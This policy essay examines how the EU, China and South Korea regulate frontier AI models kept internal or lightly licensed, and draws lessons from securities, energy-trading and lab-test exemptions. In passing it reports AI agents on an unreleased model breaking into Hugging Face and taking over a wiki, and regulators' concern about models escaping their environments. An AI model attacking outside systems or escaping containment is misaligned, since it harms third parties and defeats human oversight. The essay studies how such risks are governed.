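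The most detailed document is the model report, which goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It describes the model's risks and safeguards and how the developer has used the model, including to build, oversee or test other models. It also outlines how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months and whether it will use other AI to do so.

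This information about Model A would be very useful, but the AI Office may never receive it. Developers normally submit the report by the time they place a model on the market. The Code can't easily require it earlier, because the Code explains how to meet duties in the Act, and those duties fall on providers of models that reach the market.

A release therefore triggers duties that also cover earlier internal use. If a developer uses a model internally for six months and then sells it, the report should cover those six months, though officials will only read about them afterwards. If the developer keeps the model and releases only a successor, the successor's report may mention that another model helped to build it, and the AI Office could first learn of the unreleased model that way. If the developer releases neither, there is no report.

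### The July break-in and the German wiki

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an unreleased research prototype that OpenAI was testing. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to models already on the market. He compares AI unfavourably with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft.

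Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. Both claims could be true because the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. If that model was already on sale in the EU when its agents attacked Hugging Face, Article 2(8) would no longer exempt tests of it. Switching off some of its safeguards probably didn't make it a different model, because the Commission requires a lot of retraining before it recognises a new one. If only the research prototype had taken part, this argument would fail, and Küsters's reading would be hard to answer.

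The Commission may have a third approach in mind. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell frontier models, so the Commission could ask whether they developed those models safely, without first proving that the Act covers every prototype. This argument seems promising for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Claude models that later went on sale, but it would not help with Model C, whose developer has released nothing.

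OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident and later sent it a report on the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the second report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which according to The Next Web allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

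It isn't clear that either deadline applied, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown serious harm. If they ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could also argue that Article 55 didn't apply. Sending a report doesn't settle these questions. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's reporting template, filing is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a cautious company might report an incident even if it believed it had no duty to.

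Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as confirming that the AI Office knew about a security incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. For now, companies seem to make that judgement themselves.

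### What the AI Office has decided so far

The AI Office has not yet publicly decided whether the Act covers tests like these. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and an implementing regulation followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, that regulation sets out how the Commission gets access to a model, appoints independent experts and runs proceedings that may end in a fine.

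The Commission first used the powers that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said one topic was security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

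In November, according to Uuk, the Commission sent the two companies a further, more specific request. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was preparing formal investigations and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

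These requests give the AI Office some influence over internal models even though the law is uncertain. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that the Commission can fine a provider simply for refusing an information request or giving misleading answers. A company that sells one frontier model would risk a fine by ignoring questions about an internal one, although it could dispute whether the Act entitles the AI Office to the answers.

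The penalties suit released models better. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Act covered Model C, its developer could therefore be fined even with no revenue, but €15 million is less than 1% of what the company spends in a year. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the July break-in ended before the Commission could impose fines, which gives OpenAI another possible defence.

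In September, a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These powers are in Article 93 of the Act, which lets the Commission restrict a model's availability on the market. Withdrawing or recalling a model does nothing if only its developer has it. The Act has no obvious equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's proposed power to suspend internal use.

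### China's exemption for services that don't reach the public

Under Article 2, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The article expressly excludes companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. This exclusion covers Models A and C, however much computing power they use.

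The Cyberspace Administration of China's April 2023 draft had no such exclusion. Its Article 2 mentioned the research, development and use of generative AI products together with services to the public. English translations often present these as separate activities, which would have brought internal research within the rules. The Chinese sentence can also mean research and development that leads to a public service, so the draft may have been narrower than it looks in English, but the final version removed the ambiguity.

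Officials probably narrowed the text to avoid holding back Chinese developers, who were then behind their American rivals. They softened other provisions too. The draft would have required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and to retrain a model within three months to stop it repeating prohibited content. The final measures require effective steps to improve the data and set no three-month limit. China's main economic planning agency and its science and industry ministries also joined the cyberspace regulator in issuing them.

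The exclusion also suits the measures' purpose. Much of the text concerns what the public might read or see, including politically forbidden content, and the public doesn't see the output of a model that only engineers use. The exclusion is much less suited to the risks of theft and escaping agents.

Whether the measures cover Model B is less certain. They count companies that offer generative AI through a programming interface as providers, but they apply only if the service reaches the public. If the forty customers use Model B only for their own work, its developer can probably rely on the exclusion. Once a customer builds a public chatbot on it, the measures apply to that service. The provider of a service that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

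Other Chinese rules apply to some research before release. Trial measures on science and technology ethics, in force since December 2023, require organisations doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas to set up a review committee. Outside experts must also review certain projects, such as those to develop highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that could endanger people's safety or health. In August 2025, the industry ministry proposed a version specifically for AI. These reviews could cover parts of Model A's development, but whether they apply depends on a project's subject, not the model's capability.

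*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. China's general cybersecurity rules would also require companies to report some serious incidents on their own networks. In January 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law added a clause calling for better AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but the clause states policy more than it imposes duties on developers. None of these measures requires a company to notify the state just because its staff use a frontier model.

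Some Chinese scholars would go further. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences first published a model AI law in 2023, which is an academic proposal and not a government bill. It would require companies to get a permit to develop, as well as to supply, any AI on a list of sensitive types. Model A might need a permit if its type were on the list.

### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places most of its duties on "AI business operators". These are companies that develop AI and provide it to others, or that offer products and services using another company's AI. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It exempts AI used solely for national defence or security, but has no general exemption for research.

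Article 32 adds safety duties for AI systems trained with a large amount of computing power. The government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 total operations, the same as California's. An operator must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must also send the results to the science ministry.

In South Korea, reaching 10^26 operations isn't enough on its own. The ministry also considers how advanced the technology is and how widely and seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. When the Act took effect, officials reportedly knew of no model anywhere that met all the conditions. The EU gives compute much more weight. A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold, has to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

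It is unclear whether Article 32 covers Model A. The developer sells other AI, which makes it an AI business operator. The article refers to an operator's systems above the threshold and does not expressly require that outsiders use them, so read literally, it covers Model A. The developer could argue that the Act as a whole concerns AI that companies provide to others. Model C's developer has a simpler defence, because it provides AI to nobody and so is probably not an operator.

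The Act is clearly meant to cover products like Model B. It also sets separate duties for "high-impact" AI, which it identifies by tasks such as loan screening and energy supply. The bank and the power company from the earlier example could therefore bring Model B under those duties, even if no member of the public ever used it.

The maximum fine is very small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). An operator that violates the safety duties can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the violation, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer would probably comply to protect its reputation or its relations with the ministry.

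### The three models compared

The table assumes that each company uses or supplies its model within the jurisdiction concerned.

| | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | The duties for models apply if its work is essential to the developer's products or affects people's rights, and are disputed otherwise | Outside the Interim Measures | Arguably covered, because the developer sells other AI |
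| Model B | Covered from the first European licence | Probably outside, until a customer uses it to serve the public | Covered, with extra safety duties if it meets the ministry's other conditions |
| Model C | Probably outside the duties for models, because there is no product for it to be essential to | Outside the Interim Measures | Probably outside, because the developer provides AI to nobody |

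Location could matter more than any of these tests. Safe Superintelligence, for example, started with offices in California and Israel. If nobody in the EU uses its model or the model's output, the Act would hardly apply. Pistillo points out that the Act can cover a foreign developer if staff in Europe use the results of an internal model running abroad, but a developer could avoid this by keeping those results away from its European offices. Even then, an escaped agent could attack a server in Paris from a data centre in Texas. To bring the developer under the Act on that basis, the Commission would have to argue that the attack was output "used in the Union", which would stretch the meaning of that phrase.

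## What securities law learned from exempting private offerings

Frontier AI laws are too new to show how an exemption works over decades. American securities law has exempted private offerings since 1933. Defenders of an AI exemption have borrowed the central idea of the securities exemption, that people who can look after themselves don't need the state's protection. But Congress wrote the securities law to protect buyers, whereas an AI model can harm people who never dealt with its developer.

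### The bargain of 1933

Congress passed the Securities Act after the stock market crash of 1929. The Act requires a company to describe an investment honestly before selling it, but doesn't forbid the sale of a bad one. Under section 5, a company that wants to sell shares or bonds must file a registration statement covering its business, finances and risks, and can't complete a sale until the statement takes effect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has enforced these rules since 1934.

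Section 4 exempts a company's sales "not involving any public offering", so an inventor who sells a tenth of her company to an uncle doesn't have to register the sale. A House committee explained at the time that there was no practical need for the law in such cases, or that the benefit to the public was too remote. Companies can avoid the disclosure that registration requires by staying private, but then they can raise money from fewer people. Congress never defined "public offering", and the Supreme Court didn't define it until twenty years later.

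### Ralston Purina's "key employees"

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co.* (1953), concerned a company that sold shares only to its own staff. Ralston Purina made animal feed and cereal and had about 7,000 employees. Between 1947 and 1951, it sold employees nearly $2 million of stock without registering it. The company said it had offered the shares only to "key employees", but it defined the term so loosely that an employee could qualify by being ambitious, sympathetic to management and likely to win promotion. The buyers included a stenographer, an electrician and a "chow loading foreman", and some earned less than $3,000 a year.

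Two lower courts accepted the exemption because the company had chosen its own staff as buyers for a sensible reason, to spread ownership through the business. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the exemption depended on whether the buyers needed the Act's protection, and that an offering to people "able to fend for themselves" was not public. The test was whether the buyers had access to the kind of information a registration statement would contain. A senior executive might have it, but nobody had shown that the foreman did. The Court also noted that an employer can put pressure on staff to buy.

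The SEC wanted a rule that an offering to a large number of people could never be exempt. The Court refused, because an offering could be public "whether to few or many". The SEC could still consider the number of people when deciding which offerings to investigate. The Court also required a company that claims the exemption to prove that its buyers were well informed.

Registration would not have cost Ralston Purina much. Justice Clark, who wrote the opinion, told the Chief Justice in a letter a week before the decision that registering the first offering would have cost less than $2,500 (Clark, 1953). He left this out of the opinion because it had no bearing on the legal question.

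The ruling counts against exempting Model A on the ground that its 2,000 users work for the developer. Engineers on the safety team may have seen the model's test results, but a payroll clerk who uses it to draft letters probably hasn't. Under the Court's reasoning, the developer would have to prove that its staff knew enough, and their employment alone wouldn't prove it. Having only forty customers wouldn't justify exempting Model B either, unless those customers had the test results.

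The Court's test also has a practical weakness, because a company can't be sure that its buyers can fend for themselves until a judge agrees. The sample clause's limit of 50 customers is much cruder, but a developer can tell in advance whether it complies. Securities regulators eventually adopted rules that gave companies the same kind of certainty.

### How the exemption grew

In 1982, the SEC adopted Regulation D, which guarantees an exemption to any company that meets its conditions. Its most important part, Rule 506, lets a company raise an unlimited amount from any number of "accredited investors" and up to 35 other people who understand finance well enough to judge the deal. Most accredited individuals qualify through an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million.

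Wealth is fairly easy to check but a poor substitute for the Court's test. A dentist with $1 million in savings may know no more about a start-up than the foreman knew about Ralston Purina. The SEC has never adjusted the dollar limits for inflation, so they have become easier to meet. A net worth of $1 million in 1982 would be about $3.3 million in 2025 prices. Congress tightened the wealth test a little in 2010 by excluding the value of a person's main home, but 13% of the American population now qualifies, according to the SEC's *Staff Report* for its 2025 fiscal year.

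Later changes removed other limits. Investors used to be wary of private securities partly because they were hard to resell. Rule 144A, adopted in 1990, lets large institutions, generally those with at least $100 million invested in securities, trade these securities with one another. In 1996, the National Securities Markets Improvement Act stopped states from reviewing Rule 506 offerings. Before that, a company raising money from investors in ten states might have had to satisfy ten sets of rules.

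The 1996 law also let private funds, which pool investors' money to buy stakes in companies, take on more investors without registering as investment companies. According to NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs*, the limit had been 100 investors. The law removed that limit for funds whose investors were all "qualified purchasers", meaning individuals with at least $5 million in investments or institutions with at least $25 million.

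Congress also decided in 1964 that a private company with enough assets must start reporting publicly once it has 500 shareholders of record, even if it has never sold a share to the public. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not accredited investors, and stopped counting most employees who receive shares as pay. It also let companies advertise private offerings if they verify that every buyer is accredited.

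A shareholder "of record" is a name on the company's books, so a fund that invests for 300 people can count as one. The sample clause's limit on customers has the same flaw, since a large bank and a tiny firm each count as one customer.

Access to private investments has continued to widen. In March 2025, SEC staff accepted that a company advertising a private offering can usually rely on a large minimum investment and a written assurance from the buyer, instead of examining tax returns or bank statements. In September 2026, the SEC proposed rule changes that could lead funds open to ordinary investors to offer more private-market strategies. It also asked for comments on letting people qualify as accredited by passing an exam or holding a credential, such as an accountant's licence. An exam would be closer to the Ralston Purina test than a bank balance is, because it measures understanding,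 but even an expert can't judge a company without seeing its accounts.

Exempt offerings now raise about as much money as registered ones. The SEC staff's figures, which exclude investment funds and mostly cover the year to June 2025, add up to about $1.4 trillion for each. Initial public offerings (IPOs) raised only $47 billion. Public companies also use exempt offerings, so the totals by type of company are different, with public companies raising $1.5 trillion and private ones $840 billion. Private funds held $31 trillion in assets at the end of 2024.

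This outcome, which Congress did not plan in 1933, came from a series of changes. Most had a reasonable purpose, such as sparing companies duplicate state reviews. Each had supporters who knew what they would gain, while the investors who lost protection often didn't know they had lost it. An AI exemption could widen in the same way. Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview expanded quickly, and the company could have made a good case for each addition. An expiry date on the exemption itself, as well as on each developer's use of it, would make legislators periodically review its total effect.

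### Why fewer companies go public

The number of companies listed on American exchanges fell by 44% between 2000 and June 2025, from 6,258 to 3,518, according to SEC staff. It had already dropped to 3,874 by 2010. Companies backed by venture capital also stay private for longer. In 2014, 1,446 of them were still private at least eight years after their first round of venture funding. By August 2024 there were 6,364, with a combined value of about $1.8 trillion.

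Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2020) studied whether the 1996 law contributed to this in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*. To separate the law's effect from other changes in the late 1990s, including the dot-com boom and bust, they compared late-stage start-ups with early-stage ones. Late-stage start-ups need large sums, often from investors in several states, so ending state review should have helped them a great deal. It should have helped early-stage start-ups less, because they raise less money from fewer investors, many of them nearby.

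To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose the share of late-stage funding rounds that brought in an investor from another state rose from 30% before the law to 50% after it, while the early-stage share rose from 20% to 25%. The boom should have affected both groups, so the researchers subtract the early-stage increase of five percentage points from the late-stage increase of 20 and credit the law with the remaining 15. This is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. A boom that especially favoured older start-ups would make the law's effect look larger than it was.

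Ewens and Farre-Mensa found that late-stage start-ups gained more out-of-state funding than early-stage ones after 1996. The law increased the supply of private capital, and start-ups could grow to a size that few private firms had reached before. Of the firms that received their first funding in 1994, 26% eventually went public, a much larger share than among those founded after the law. Ewens and Farre-Mensa think the share fell because founders like to keep control of their companies and plentiful private money gave them the bargaining power to do so, not because the IPO market failed.

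The study is good evidence that the law made private money easier to raise, but weaker evidence about how much of the fall in IPOs the law caused. Ewens and Farre-Mensa became more cautious on this point. In a 2018 draft they called deregulation "a key driver" of the decline, but in the published abstract they called the 1996 law "one of a number of factors". The 2012 change can't have been a main cause, because 87% of the fall in listed companies between 2000 and 2025 had happened by 2010.

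De Fontenay, a law professor at Duke University, thinks the benefits of going public fell because companies no longer had to do so to raise large amounts of money. Many people instead blame the cost of being a public company, especially since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 imposed stricter accounting rules. De Fontenay (2017) replies that the decline in listed companies began well before that act. Her slides for an SEC committee (de Fontenay, 2023) give a count of 7,322 in 1996, which markets have not approached since.

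Her more original argument, in *The Deregulation of Private Capital and the Decline of the Public Company*, is that private companies have been "free-riding" on what public companies disclose. An investor valuing a private software firm, for example, can look up a listed competitor's profit margins and market value. The listed competitor bears the cost of disclosure, in effect subsidising a rival that pays nothing. As more companies choose to be private, less public information is available, so de Fontenay doubts that the arrangement can last.

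One good reply is that private capital has paid for a great deal of growth. Venture capital funds invested $215 billion in 2024, much of it in young companies that might have struggled to find money elsewhere. Another is that companies avoid the stock market for reasons that have little to do with securities law. Karolyi and Stulz (2018) and their co-authors argue that public markets still suit firms with factories and equipment, but not young firms whose value lies mostly in intangibles such as ideas and software. According to a summary of Davis, in *Post-Corporate*, companies can now rent much of what they once had to build, so they have less need to raise money from the public. Tougher competition may also lead small firms to sell themselves to larger ones, which is one of several hypotheses LexBlog lists. About 4,000 mergers between public companies took place from 1996 to 2020.

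These replies are convincing about the causes of the decline, and they make it hard to call the exemption a mistake. But they don't address de Fontenay's worry about information, because private companies publish equally little whether they are thriving or failing.

Both studies are relevant to AI, but de Fontenay's argument applies better. The 1996 law gave companies a new way to raise the money they needed. An exemption for internal models would only save a developer some compliance costs, so it would probably affect behaviour less than the 1996 law did, at least while those costs are low.

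Free-riding on public information already happens with AI. Developers learn from the faults that users and outside researchers find in released models, including competitors' models, and can use what they learn to improve models that outsiders can't examine. Reviewers also depend on public information, as METR did when it assessed the risk from Claude Opus 4.6. If the leading developers kept their best models in-house, everyone would have less of this evidence, and reports to a regulator would have to replace it.

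### Long-Term Capital Management

Hedge funds relied on similar exemptions. They raised money only from institutions and wealthy people, who were among the investors best able to fend for themselves. They did not advertise widely, and typically either had no more than 100 owners or required a large minimum investment. In return, they did not have to report to the SEC or limit their borrowing.

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was one of the best-known hedge funds. It bet mainly that small differences in price between similar investments would shrink. The profit on each bet was tiny relative to its size, so the fund borrowed heavily to bet very large amounts. It had about $4.8 billion of its owners' money at the start of 1998, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, and held more than $125 billion in assets that year. With $26 in assets for every dollar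 its owners had put in or earned, the fund would lose all of their money if those assets fell in value by just under 4%.

In August 1998, Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and frightened investors around the world moved into the safest bonds. LTCM had bet that certain price differences would shrink, but they widened. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together a group of banks, and 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion to keep the fund from collapsing. A U.S. House committee chairman later called this an "extraordinary intervention" to avert danger to the financial system.

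The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that LTCM's investors, creditors and trading partners "did not provide an effective check on its overall activities". The trading partners included some of the world's largest banks, which had strong reasons to protect their own money. If they couldn't restrain LTCM, it seems optimistic to expect Model B's forty customers to restrain its developer, especially when most of the possible losses would fall on other people.

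Government supervisors did no better. The summary of *Long-Term Capital Management*, a 1999 report by Congress's audit office, says regulators concentrated on individual firms and markets and did not look at connections between industries. If fifteen banks each financed $8 billion of a fund's investments, each bank's supervisor would see one fairly ordinary client, and nobody would see the $120 billion total.

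The fund was also unusual. Most hedge funds reporting to the futures regulator held less than two dollars of assets for each dollar of capital. The whole industry had at most $300 billion in capital, compared with $4.1 trillion in assets at commercial banks. A rule aimed at the average hedge fund, or at the industry's share of the market, would have missed the danger. A rule aimed at the average AI developer would have the same flaw, since one company with very large computing resources could matter more than hundreds of small ones.

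### Form PF

The working group recommended making more information about hedge funds public but decided against regulating them directly. American Banker's *Clinton Panel* quotes the group's warning that direct regulation "could drive them offshore" and might be costly and ineffective. The SEC later adopted a rule requiring more hedge fund managers to register, but a federal court struck it down in 2006. Congress required most large managers to register and report in 2010, after a much bigger financial crisis. They began filing Form PF, a confidential report on their funds, in 2012, fourteen years after LTCM's rescue.

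The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026) explains that managers who control at least $150 million in private funds must file the form, which covers the funds' operations and strategies. It goes to the SEC, the futures regulator and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators that watches for dangers to the whole financial system. Managers don't need permission for their investments, and their competitors can't read the reports.

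This is the closest securities law comes to a conditional exemption for Model A. It partly answers the objection that reports on internal models would reveal secrets, because hedge funds also depend on secrecy and have filed such reports for more than a decade. The form's advantage over the confidential summaries that AI developers send to California is that every manager reports the same figures, so officials can calculate totals that no single firm knows. Frontier developers could use a standard form to report how much computing power they use for internal models, or how many agents they run without human review.

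In April 2026, the SEC and CFTC proposed raising the Form PF filing threshold to $1 billion. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026), the SEC expects this to exempt about half the managers who now file, while the remaining reports would still cover more than 90% of private fund assets. A high threshold can therefore remove much of the reporting burden without losing much information. That is encouraging for laws that apply only to the largest AI developers, but the comparison is imperfect because a small developer might one day build or steal a dangerous model, whereas a small fund can't do much damage to the financial system.

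The history of Form PF also shows how reporting duties can weaken. Regulators adopted more detailed requirements in 2024 and have postponed them several times. In August 2026 they moved the compliance date to 1 July 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026), to allow time to consider the April proposal, which may remove some of the new requirements. That proposal would also end quarterly reports on certain events at private equity funds and some of the prompt reports that large hedge fund managers must now make. These cuts may be sensible, but the President's Working Group on Financial Markets warned in 1999 that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time", and pressure to cut reports tends to grow in years when nothing goes wrong.

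Form PF also has a gap. Archegos Capital Management invested its founder's fortune, so it had no outside clients and did not have to file. When it collapsed in 2021, the banks that had financed it lost about $10 billion. Model C's developer would similarly escape several AI laws because it has no customers or revenue.

### Losses that the buyer does not bear

Supporters of an AI exemption can fairly say that the securities exemption has mostly worked. Companies have made a great many private sales since 1933, and very few put anyone but the buyers at risk. The table shows why this record may not carry over to frontier models.

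| Exempt activity | Who agrees to the risk | Who else can lose |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up sells shares privately | The buyers | Usually few people, such as unpaid suppliers |
| A hedge fund borrows heavily | Its investors and lenders | Other firms in the same markets, and their customers |
| Staff use Model A | The developer and, to some extent, its staff | Anyone whose systems an escaped agent attacks |
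| Forty companies license Model B | The developer and the forty companies | Loan applicants turned down in error, and households that lose power |

A private investor can lose only what she paid, and she can ask for a lower price if the company looks risky. A clinic that loses power because of Model B gets no discount for the risk, and its losses aren't limited to an amount it chose to invest. LTCM is therefore a better comparison than an ordinary private offering, because its failure threatened people who had never invested in it. Congress eventually responded to that kind of risk by adding duties, even though the investors could look after themselves.

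The securities exemption also leaves the law against fraud in place, so a private company that doesn't have to register its shares still can't lie to sell them. Newsroom America reports that on 30 September 2026 the SEC charged a private fund manager, Meyer Global Management, with defrauding investors in funds that held interests in SpaceX and other companies before they went public. The SEC had also sued Theranos, a blood-testing company that raised its money privately.

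Fraud law helps people who relied on a false statement. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives the public similar protection. But the break-in at Hugging Face did not result from the company believing something OpenAI had said. Hugging Face probably didn't know that the research model existed. To protect outsiders like Hugging Face, an AI exemption would have to keep liability for the harm itself as well as for fraud.

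Securities law tries to keep privately sold shares from reaching the public. Buyers usually have to wait six months or a year before reselling them on the open market. A ban on onward supply would serve the same purpose for Model B. But a share has one owner at a time, and the company or its agent keeps a list of owners, while nobody keeps a list of who holds copies of stolen weights.

Despite these differences, the Court's reasoning in Ralston Purina applies better here than the dollar limits that later replaced it. The Court asked which people the law was meant to protect and whether they needed that protection. That test supports lifting the duties that serve a model's users, once those users have the information they need. It doesn't support lifting the duties that protect outsiders, because the users' expertise doesn't make a hospital or a website owner outside the company able to fend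 for itself.

AI rules should also adopt securities law's burden of proof, which falls on the company claiming the exemption. Ralston Purina knew what its employees had read, while the SEC could only guess. The developer of an internal model likewise holds the logs, the test results and the list of people with access, so it can produce that evidence far more easily than a regulator can find it.

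## How firms have used exemptions in other industries

A company that sells shares privately must be able to prove that it qualifies for the exemption. American regulators have often required less of energy traders, medical laboratories and research vessels, whose exemptions resemble those proposed for restricted access, internal use and research in AI. The best-known cases drew attention because people lost money or died, so we can't use them to estimate how often firms misuse exemptions, but they show how a business can arrange its activities to qualify for one.

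### Energy trading between businesses

In 2000, Congress exempted some energy derivatives from most regulation. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as natural gas. The exemption covered contracts that large commercial traders made with one another on an electronic market. *The Enron Loophole* (Jickling, 2008), a briefing for Congress, explains that these traders were presumed to be sophisticated and not to need the government's protection. The market only had to notify the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal futures regulator, and provide basic information about its owners. Critics named the clause after Enron, the energy company that had asked for it.

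By 2006, traders could bet on gas prices by buying or selling futures on NYMEX, a regulated exchange in New York, or swaps that worked in almost the same way on ICE, an exempt electronic exchange. When a trader held more than 12,000 gas contracts for one month, NYMEX could review the position and order the trader to reduce it, but ICE had no limits on positions.

Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund with about $8 billion, held as many as 100,000 natural gas contracts for delivery in a single month. They covered about 5% of the gas the United States uses in a year, and the fund gained or lost $10 million each time the price moved by a cent. *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations based on millions of trading records, describes what happened when the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) objected.

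On 8 August 2006, NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its bet that the price of September gas would fall. Between 7 and 10 August, the fund cut this position on NYMEX from 53,979 contracts to 24,277. But it also increased its position on ICE, so its total bet grew even though NYMEX had enforced its rule. By the end of the month, it held nearly 100,000 September contracts, mostly on ICE. Brian Hunter, the fund's main gas trader, had written in April that "one thing that's nice is there are no expiration limits" on ICE.

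NYMEX couldn't routinely see what its traders held on ICE. When it reviewed the hedge fund Amaranth in late July, it saw a September position of 54,074 contracts, while the true total was 70,953. A regulator who sees only a developer's released models similarly has an incomplete view of what the developer has built.

Prices then moved against Amaranth. Its gas positions lost more than $2 billion in about three weeks, and the fund had to sell everything. The subcommittee's majority staff concluded that Amaranth's trading had also raised the price of gas for winter delivery, so utilities paid too much and passed many of the costs on to households. The minority staff were less certain, because they thought Amaranth might sometimes have been following the market and that prices might have fallen because the hurricane season ended without a major storm. The size of the harm to outsiders is therefore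 disputed, although Amaranth's move to ICE is not.

Congress changed the law in May 2008. Jickling explains that the change let the CFTC regulate a contract on an exempt electronic market if the contract played a significant part in setting prices elsewhere. The market would then have to watch for manipulation and set limits or review levels for large positions, and large traders would have to report their holdings. The CFTC (2009) first used this power on 24 July 2009, for ICE's main natural gas contract. ICE registered three days later, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *ICE agrees to be regulated after CFTC ruling on gas contract* (2009), almost three years after Amaranth's move.

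The reform changed the test from who was trading to how the trading affected other people. The same change would suit Model B. But the reform did not cover swaps that two parties negotiate privately, even though the minority staff had warned that regulating electronic markets might push traders towards them. An AI law that covered restricted access but not internal use could similarly give developers an incentive to keep their systems internal.

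### Tests that laboratories make for themselves

The exemption for medical laboratories began as a practice of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress gave the agency broad powers over medical devices in 1976, but the FDA generally didn't enforce them against laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. Papagiannopoulos explains in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that these tests were then usually few, and specialists performed them by hand in a single hospital. Laboratories still had to meet separate federal standards for staff, quality control and inspections.

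The tests later changed much more than the policy did. Large central laboratories began marketing complex genetic tests across the country, and some used the exemption for tests that didn't meet the FDA's own definition. By 2024, the agency estimated that 1,181 laboratories offered about 79,000 tests that a new rule would affect. Their business had grown under a policy suited to a much smaller one, and most of these laboratories probably hadn't changed how they operated to qualify.

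Laboratories credit the exemption with benefits. Tests for the BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, began as laboratory-developed tests. *LDTs in Flux* says laboratories typically create such tests to meet needs that existing products don't. For example, a hospital that sees five patients a year with a rare disease may have no commercial kit to buy. AMP, an association of molecular pathologists, also disputes the FDA's examples of harmful tests. It argues that these tests were a tiny fraction of the thousands in use, and that doctors rarely base treatment on a single result.

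Theranos, a blood-testing company, is the most notorious firm to have claimed the exemption for laboratory-developed tests. The SEC alleged that its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, told investors that the company's tests were laboratory-developed and needed no FDA approval, although FDA officials had told her they needed it (summarised in RAPS, 2018). Theranos offered more than 200 tests but ran at most 12 on its own device, according to BioPharma Dive and Managed Care. It ran the others on other manufacturers' machines or sent them to outside laboratories.

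Theranos's California laboratory ran about 890,000 tests a year. Federal inspectors found that the company's own devices often failed to meet its accuracy requirements. Public Citizen, a campaign group, says nearly a third of quality checks failed. In 2016, Theranos withdrew two years of results from these devices, and the laboratory regulator then revoked its certificate, as FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years* reports.

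The exemption for in-house tests made it easier to believe that Theranos could test patients before anyone outside the company had approved its device. It shouldn't be blamed for the fraud, since a dishonest company can lie under any rules. The inspectors who stopped Theranos worked under separate laboratory standards, which did not exempt in-house tests. This supports keeping basic duties and inspections for internal AI models even if the law exempts them from heavier requirements.

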